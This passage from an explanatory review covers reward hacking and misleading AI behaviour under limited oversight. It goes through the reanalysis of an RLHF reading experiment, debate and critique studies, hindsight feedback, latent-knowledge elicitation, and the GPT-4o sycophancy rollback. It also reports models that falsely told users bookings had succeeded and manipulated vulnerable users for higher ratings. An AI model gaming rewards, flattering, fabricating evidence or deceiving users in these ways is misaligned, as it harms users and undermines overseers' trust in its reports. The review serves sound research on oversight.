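Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on this work. Using the published code, they reproduced the training result for the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. This is reward hacking, where a learner gets a higher reward without getting better at the task. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5% of the time.

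They traced this to the learner's input, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

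If these estimates are right, a learner that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would score only about 56%. It might do a little better by picking up clues from the wording of the options. This may be why training on true correctness improved the reading model at all.

The reward models had even less information. During training, they received the question, the two options and the learner's argument, but no part of the story, so they couldn't tell an accurate quotation from an invented one. Because the learner usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, the main thing training could improve was how the argument sounded.

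Chandna and colleagues' complaint that the paper doesn't mention any of this is nearly right. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without a story. But it lists the learner's input the same way, even though the learner received the story's beginning, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new model with the general reward model, giving both the learner and the reward model the complete story. They needed a newer learner, Llama 3.1 8B, because the original Llama 2 7B can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. They also changed several training settings and had the learner reason before choosing an option, whereas the original chose first and then justified its choice. The new prompts refer to a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word.

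A further run kept the new model and prompts but brought back the missing and shortened stories. This gives three runs to compare:

| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Original | Cut for the learner, absent for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| Intermediate | New | Cut for the learner, absent for the reward model | Close to chance | No |
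| Full story | New | Complete for both | 72% | No |

The last two rows use the same model and prompts, but providing the full text of the story raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. This is good evidence that the original learner failed to improve largely because it and its reward model lacked the text.

The first two rows make it harder to say what caused the hacking. In the intermediate run, the stories were still missing but the hacking had already disappeared. So a missing story isn't enough to cause the hacking, and some change in the model, prompts or settings was enough to remove it. According to the reanalysis's summary, the hacking was entirely due to the missing information, but the intermediate run contradicts this.

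The missing story may still have been necessary for the original result, since the original model might also have stopped hacking if it had been able to find the right answers. Chandna and colleagues expect this, because truthful answers would have earned it much more reward. Testing this would take a run with the original prompts and the full story, ideally using Llama 2 and stories short enough for it to read in full. They didn't do such a run, and each of their longer runs took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original result looks fragile in any case, because it didn't hold up under either a change of model or a modest change of prompts.

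The result also depends on the definition of hacking. Chandna and colleagues count a run as hacking only if the reward rises and accuracy falls. The original claim about people was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. If the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, the run would not count as hacking under the stricter definition, but it could still have taught the learner to write more misleading arguments.

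Only human judges could settle that, and the reanalysis didn't use any. Even the model with 72% accuracy answered more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how often hurried readers would believe those answers. The rerun also covered only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues argue that the task-specific reward model has the same flaw because it also learned without the stories, but they didn't retrain it.

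They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. But they argue that this experiment reveals little about how strong the incentive is when developers train on labels from paid annotators.

### The reply from the original team

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, because they wanted to know whether flawed supervision would produce a model that deceives people. They described the work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known defect for study. But they had not prompted the learner to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward that a learner can exploit doesn't make the resulting deception intentional, especially since the human judges differed considerably from the reward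 model.

They also defended the setup as realistic. Popular training software often truncates inputs, and although the largest companies can afford to train on long texts, many others can't. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and pointed out that earlier research on debate had also used judges who couldn't see the text.

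Intention matters because Wen and colleagues claimed that their work differed from earlier studies, in which researchers had deliberately built misleading models, for example by training them to write faulty code in response to a trigger. Wen and colleagues found that a method that detected such a model almost perfectly did little better than chance on theirs. They concluded that misleading behaviour that arises on its own may be harder to detect.

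The reply is persuasive about the learner, since nobody instructed it to mislead anyone, but less persuasive about the training setup. The paper presents its methods as standard practice and contrasts them with "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", so few readers would have expected a reward model that scores arguments about a text it can't see. If the flaws were part of the design, the paper should have said so.

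Withholding the story also imitates time pressure poorly, because someone with three minutes can still look up a suspicious quotation. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the debate study that supplied the labels lacked the full story but had a tool that verified quotations, and some also heard from an opposing debater. The reward model had neither the tool nor an opposing debater.

Shortening the learner's copy, however, limits what the learner knows and doesn't imitate a hurried trainer. The best argument for shortening it is that other developers do the same. If they do, the experiment is a useful warning about what can happen when a model has to argue for answers it can't know.

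### The programming result holds up better

The programming reward came from running the learner's programs, so missing text could not make its measurements inaccurate. But the reanalysis found that the experiment's code truncated text here too, cutting off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limiting the learner's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which was one reason the programs were hard to judge.

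Still, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training. The control is also more informative in this task, because when the reward required a program to pass every test, correctness improved and judges' confidence became better calibrated, even though the researchers report no change to the length limits.

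The result is fairly intuitive, since a learner rewarded for passing two easy tests will write programs that pass easy tests, and a hurried person mostly writes easy tests. The judges' tests differed from those used in training, so the learner's tricks did carry over to real people. But the experiment used ten judges, and the researchers deliberately modelled the reward on people's weakest habit, so it demonstrates the effect without showing how large it would be in ordinary RLHF.

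### Three views in one experiment

The dispute would have been much shorter if the paper had included a table like this one:

| | Human judge | Reward during training | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | Question, options, argument and whole story, for three minutes | Question, options and argument | Question, options and the beginning of the story |
| **Programming** | Problem, program and the results of the judge's own tests, for ten minutes | Results of two easy tests | Problem, with the end missing in about a third of cases |

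In the reading task, the judge had access to more of the story than the learner did, whereas the usual worry about partial observability is that the learner will exploit something only it can see. The reading model usually lacked the information to tell whether its answers were correct, so it wasn't hiding the truth from its judges. Training against a reward model that couldn't check its answers taught it to sound right, and the same style convinced people who had only a limited ability to check.

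The judges also gave their verdicts after training had finished, so they didn't train anything. Their mistakes resemble deceptive inflation, but the theory concerns overestimates by the trainer, which here was the reward model. The experiment therefore tests whether tricks that work on an automatic reward also work on people, but it doesn't directly test what a learner learns from hurried people's labels.

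Each gap in the table calls for a different remedy. If the learner lacks the text, even a perfect reward can't teach it to answer questions about that text. If the reward model lacks the text, better human judges won't help, because their knowledge can't reach the learner. If the judge has the text but not enough time to use it, more time or better tools might help. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only what its judges saw. The study should also report what the people who supplied the training labels saw, if they weren't the judges.

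*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of computer-use agents, shows why this information is useful. In one test, the judges saw only the last five screenshots of each task, and 88% of their errors were false positives. On tasks longer than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and their false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The paper attributes this to the judges' limited view, since five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed. Long tasks may be harder to judge for other reasons, but because the paper specifies what the judges saw, other researchers can test its explanation by showing judges more screenshots.

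### Follow-ups with AI judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human judges since the reanalysis. Several studies from 2026 have looked for the same effect using AI judges, mostly in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers automatically. These judges can read the whole problem, so a missing text can't explain any effect the studies find.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the problem and the solution but not the learner's private reasoning. When the learner trained without an opposing critic, its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The learner had become better at the problems than the judge, which could solve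 only about two thirds of them itself. The judge's limitation was closer to a lack of expertise than to a lack of data.

A judge can also miss simple mistakes. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026), the judge accepted an answer in which the learner correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

The same paper shows why training a second model on true correctness is useful. When an AI judge supplied the reward, neither a learner with 1.5 billion parameters nor one with 0.5 billion clearly improved in accuracy. When the reward was true correctness, the larger learner gained about 5 percentage points, so the judge had limited its progress. The smaller learner still showed no detectable gain, so its lack of progress wasn't evidence against the judge. The rerun of the reading task similarly showed that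 the original learner's lack of progress was partly due to its input.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports fabrication similar to the invented evidence in the reading task. Its model was rewarded for how far it moved a simulated listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps in one set of tests. This shows how quickly fabrication can grow when it is rewarded and nothing penalises it. But persuasion was the stated goal, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to be correct would start to fabricate.

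*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the original experiment. A small language model answered school-level maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on its verdicts. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the learner hadn't merely found a quirk of its own judge. A version trained on true correctness showed no such inflation.

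The judge could always see the whole problem, but it did much better when it had to work out its own answer first. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers as correct, compared with 71.9% when its prompt merely told it to redo the calculation. Seeing the problem was evidently not enough if the judge didn't use that information independently of the answer it was judging. We don't know whether hurried people would improve as much, and they would often lack the time to solve the problem themselves.

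Zhou also derives a limit on this kind of failure that helps to interpret the reading experiment. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers and a share a of them are correct, then

p − a ≤ 1 − a

This holds because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. A learner that is right half the time can inflate its apparent accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, while one that is right 72% of the time can inflate it by at most 28. Giving the reading model the full story lowered this maximum, and in that sense left less room for deception.

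But the limit applies only to the overall gap, and individual mistakes can still be convincing. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

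## Experiments that give the evaluator more information

In the rerun of the reading task, giving the learner and the reward model the full text of the story raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. Researchers have also given evaluators other information, such as how a piece of advice turned out or what an opponent says is wrong with an answer. This sometimes makes judgments much more accurate, but several kinds of help that sound useful made no difference, and a few made them worse.

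### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

Someone who has just asked a chatbot which television to buy can say whether the conversation was pleasant, but doesn't yet know whether the recommended television is the right one. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulation of what the user does next and what results.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has a table of prices and features that the shopper can't see. The shopper needs one particular feature. If the product they buy has it, their true utility is

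U = (lowest price of any product with the feature) / (price paid)

U is −1 if the product lacks the feature and 0 if the shopper buys nothing. Suppose two televisions have the 8K resolution the shopper needs, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. U is 1 for buying the cheaper one, 0.77 for the more expensive one, and −1 for a $1,010 television without 8K.

The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 preference pairs for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course) and trained on 10,000 of them. The training labels therefore came from a language model, and people took part only in later tests.

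These are the results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping adviser. In the hindsight condition, the simulated shopper learned about the product they had bought but not the other two.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on the labels | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
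| Directly on the labels | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. For the average to be that low, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, utility rose instead, to 0.18, which is still far below 1.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. If the simulator doesn't read the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't raise its reward by causing them. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, true utility was still 0.12.

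They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 online participants. Each person questioned one of the chatbots, which gave prewritten replies. The participants then decided whether to buy a product and rated the conversation. Afterward, buyers learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
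|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so their ratings would have given a trainer no reason to prefer the more honest one. The stakes were low, though, because nobody spent their own money and the task took about five minutes.

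In a separate check on the AI judge, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority agreed with it every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten pairs, the result is also consistent with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

Hindsight shows people only the outcome of the choice they made. In one failure case, a $770 dishwasher and a $950 one both had the adjustable racks the shopper wanted, but the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one as the only suitable option. The shopper bought it, for a true utility of 0.81. Seeing the outcome would confirm that it had the racks but would not reveal that the cheaper one did too. Similarly, participants who bought nothing never found out whether they had missed something good, so this kind of hindsight would not correct a chatbot that talked people out of sensible purchases.

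The evaluator also has to wait long enough. If they stop watching after N steps, their estimate of the difference in utility between two policies can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can reach 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than about 0.05 after 50.

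### Showing the judge the source

The reward model in the original reading task scored arguments about a story it wasn't given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this kind of omission affects AI judges. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

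Kumar and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items they flag and the share of sound items they leave alone. Random guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, three judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source.

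With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors that they found with the whole source. If this is also true of people, someone with a long story and only three minutes might do well by reading just the most relevant page, provided that something other than the learner chose it.

Other material can lower a judge's precision. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Presumably the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

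Complaints from a judge that can't see the instructions can be worse than no feedback. In one test, a system revised its answers using such a judge's reports, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without giving it the reports raised the share to 87%. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set, so these measurements are more trustworthy than the theory that prompted them.

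### Critiques and fact-checking aids

Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at writing critiques.

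Critics invent problems as well as finding real ones, so a longer list of flaws doesn't guarantee a better verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) dealt with this by having contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Contractors then rated critiques of the code on how much they covered and whether they included imaginary bugs or nitpicks.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually correct. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these harder sentences.

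Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that raised it significantly. When the AI also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters did much better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing versions of the AI's case, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

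The best combination let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the remaining sentences with quoted evidence. It was 91.3% accurate, better than either the AI or people alone. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Professional annotators get far more practice than these raters had, so the later round may better predict how they would respond.

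An experiment can also make help look effective even though people would have done better by copying the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People answered once alone and again after questioning GPT-3.5, which had the right answer to exactly three of each person's four questions. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but anyone who accepted every one of the model's answers would have scored 75%.

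Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but less willing to follow the model in general, and there was no significant gain overall. In a second study, people checked a model's answers by researching them online and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### Debate over a text that the judge can't read

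In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and others proposed in 2018 that developers train AI systems to win such debates. A judge who can't see the evidence would then hear each answer challenged by a system that can. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges who had not read the full text one argument for each answer. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, judges did about as well without the arguments as with them.

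Longer debates between skilled people worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Software marked these quotations as genuine, so debaters couldn't pass off invented ones. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

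Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in a condition called consultancy, where the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic stand-in for RLHF, since a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right only half the time.

In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the expert withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. In debate, 46% happened because the honest debater missed a good argument or piece of evidence, which more skilled debaters should do less often. However, when GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

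*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supplied the judgments for Wen and colleagues' reading task. It strengthened AI debaters by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most persuasive, and judges then answered more accurately. People who could read the text themselves answered about 89% of the hard questions in this collection correctly, although they had to choose from four answers instead of two. Judges see only the parts of the text that the debaters find and choose to quote, so they miss any decisive sentence that both debaters overlook.

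### Debate when the judge can see everything

If the judge already has all the evidence but lacks the expertise to use it, a debate can help only by improving their reasoning. Results in this setting are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

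Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results favour debate, but the debate group started lower. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points.

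Carro and colleagues found that weighting each human judge's vote by their confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion after a debate did not improve it. Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A critic read another model's answer to a coding or logic problem and said whether it agreed, which helped the AI judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment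 can't show whether one alone would be enough.

Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, with false-positive rates falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. Reducing false positives helps training more than reducing false negatives, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

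Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training. Adding a critic to their maths experiment raised the learner's peak accuracy by about two percentage points, to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed there much longer than without the critic. Training on true correctness reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes leaves too little room to explain a subtle error. Neither the critic nor the judge could see the learner's private reasoning.

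### Splitting a budget between cheap and costly labels

Giving the evaluator a full view usually costs more, because someone has to run the program, read the story or open the drawer. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between a few accurate labels and many unreliable ones. They trained Llama-3 8B to classify answers to questions about text, first on the unreliable labels and then on the accurate ones. In one set of experiments, an accurate label cost a notional $1 and an unreliable one $0.10.

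| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a very small budget, it is best to buy only cheap labels, because the money would buy too few accurate ones to train on. With a large budget, it is best to buy only accurate labels. In between, a mixture is best. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,220 cheap labels for $122 and 135 accurate ones for $135.

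More capable models need fewer labels, presumably because they can already produce most of the correct answers and only have to learn which question to answer. In another test, ten accurate examples were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92%.

The cheap labels in these experiments came from a much smaller language model, not from people with a poor view. This matters because people who share a blind spot all make the same mistake. For the robot that has to put a bottle opener in a drawer, a comparison might cost $0.10 from the front camera and $1 if the evaluator can also see inside. At those prices, $257 would buy 2,570 front-camera labels, which would help teach the robot to move smoothly and close the drawer but would contain no information about whether the opener was inside. If evaluators who can see inside prefer the clip with the opener in the drawer 73% of the time, a majority vote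 of about 11 of them has a 5% chance of being wrong. The $1 labels are therefore best spent on clips that look alike from the front.

Choosing those clips automatically is difficult. One of Mallen and Belrose's methods buys accurate labels for the examples on which the partly trained model is least certain, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257. But a reward model trained on front-camera labels would confidently rate an empty, closed drawer as a success, so the method would skip the clips that most needed checking. The fact-checking system that combined AI and human ratings has a similar weakness, because people never review the AI's confident mistakes.

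*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels of unequal quality in another way. Developers tell the learner during training how good the oversight is, and after training they ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. No label shows the learner what an ideal evaluator would say, so the method relies on the learner already having some idea of this.

### Asking the learner what it knows

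The learner often has the information that its trainer lacks, so the trainer could ask for it. But it is hard to train the learner to answer truthfully when the trainer can't check its answers. In 2021, Christiano and others called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but doesn't express.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* summarises their distinction between two kinds of model. A direct translator reports what the model itself represents as true. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see. Suppose the trainer asks the robot whether the bottle opener is in the drawer, and rewards answers that match the trainer's own belief:

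| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Trainer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opener went in, in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The opener fell on the floor, in full view | No | No | No |
| The opener fell behind the drawer, out of view | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, the human simulator and the direct translator both fit perfectly, and the data don't determine which one the learner becomes. Including the third case makes training favour the simulator. If the trainer is mistaken about 20 of 1,000 training examples, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 980. Leaving out every doubtful example removes the simulator's advantage but still doesn't determine which model the learner becomes. Modelling the trainer's beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, would use a human simulator to interpret labels, but the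 learner's rewards would still have to depend on what really happened.

There is good evidence that models have knowledge they don't express. Saunders and colleagues measured how well models could detect flawed answers and how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew, which suggests that even large models recognise some errors without pointing them out.

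Researchers have since tried to read such knowledge from a model's internal activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models, in which linear probes recovered the right answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. Its method instead trains a second persona within the model to reveal this knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) locates the activations that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and adjusts them to bring the knowledge out. It identified the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

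Simpler methods can also work. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model complete it, which didn't require reading its activations.

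To score these methods, researchers need to know the right answer, so they plant the secret themselves or use questions that people can already answer. But the original problem concerns questions that the trainer can't answer. A probe fitted to examples that people can label may learn to detect what a person would believe instead of what is true, because the two match on those examples. Researchers could use a simulator to check which one the probe learned, by fitting it only to clips in which the front camera shows where the opener went and then testing it on clips in which the opener falls out of view.

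## Evidence from AI systems in use

In a laboratory, researchers can compare what a learner did with what its judge believed. Developers of commercial systems seldom have records of both for the same conversation, and they publish only some of what they find, but several have described training signals that covered only the visible part of a model's behaviour. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

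### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Its responses were noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

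OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals, which rate each response on, for example, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

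OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how a small shift in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user approval has 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.83. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80, and training then favours flattery wherever the same choice comes up.

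The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. This feedback is much like the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well on it.

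It is hard to tell how much of the damage the thumbs data did, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately can't reveal a harm that appears only when they are combined. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, OpenAI would have needed at least to compare the full update with a version that left out only that data, and it reported no such comparison.

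### Hidden consequences or a taste for flattery

OpenAI gave two different explanations of why user feedback misled it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits the case of a trainer who rates behaviour before seeing its outcome, such as a user who rates a response just after it encourages them to quit their job.

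In the later post, OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. This can happen even when nothing is hidden from users, who may read the whole reply, recognise the flattery and enjoy it anyway. The thumbs-up then accurately reflects what the user liked. Showing users more would not help, because what they enjoy in the moment conflicts with what OpenAI wants the model to do.

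The two problems overlap because flattery also conveys information. Praise for a bad business plan is pleasant, but it can give the user a false belief about the plan. Each user also sees only their own conversations, so someone who hears that their plan is brilliant can't see the model telling thousands of other people the same thing. Knowing the model's policy would help users discount the praise, but ChatGPT users know very little about that policy.

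The speed of the withdrawal suggests that much of the problem was visible in the replies. Expert testers had commented on the model's tone before the release, and OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release, before the effects of most bad decisions could have appeared. But the people who noticed were looking for patterns over many replies, and users don't do that when they press a thumbs-up button. Users' taste for flattery therefore explains the evidence at least as well as their inability to see the consequences of the replies, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

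Asking the same users to rate the replies again later would help to separate the two explanations. In the shopping-adviser experiment, people's average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point once they knew how their purchase had turned out. A similar fall for GPT-4o's flattering replies would suggest hidden consequences, while ratings that stayed high would suggest taste. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time, so it had enough people to ask.

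### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had found similar behaviour in a controlled experiment about five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained language models by reinforcement learning on simulated users' ratings, a stand-in for the thumbs-up data a product might collect. Unlike OpenAI, they chose what the users were like and could see exactly what the learner did to please them.

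The learners reliably came to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Two of the settings match the two explanations for GPT-4o. When a booking system returned an error, the learner told the user that the booking had gone through, and the user rated the conversation without knowing that this was false. In therapy-like conversations, the learner encouraged harmful habits in people who wanted to hear encouragement. Those users could read all of the advice, but they either couldn't see its outcome or didn't want to hear anything different.

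Williams and colleagues also mixed vulnerable users with others who would not reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the learner identified and manipulated them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and so of missing the manipulation. Average ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because the manipulated users are satisfied.

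The researchers then tried adding further safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic responses during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the learner sometimes manipulated users more subtly. The filtering model also has limited information, and the responses it misses still get the user's approval.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the GPT-4o case, because the learner was trained to maximise the simulated ratings. However, the researchers gave the simulated users their vulnerabilities. The experiment shows what training can do when a small group of users is vulnerable in these ways, but not how many ChatGPT users resemble them or how strongly a product's other reward signals would suppress the behaviour.

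### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to this reasoning.

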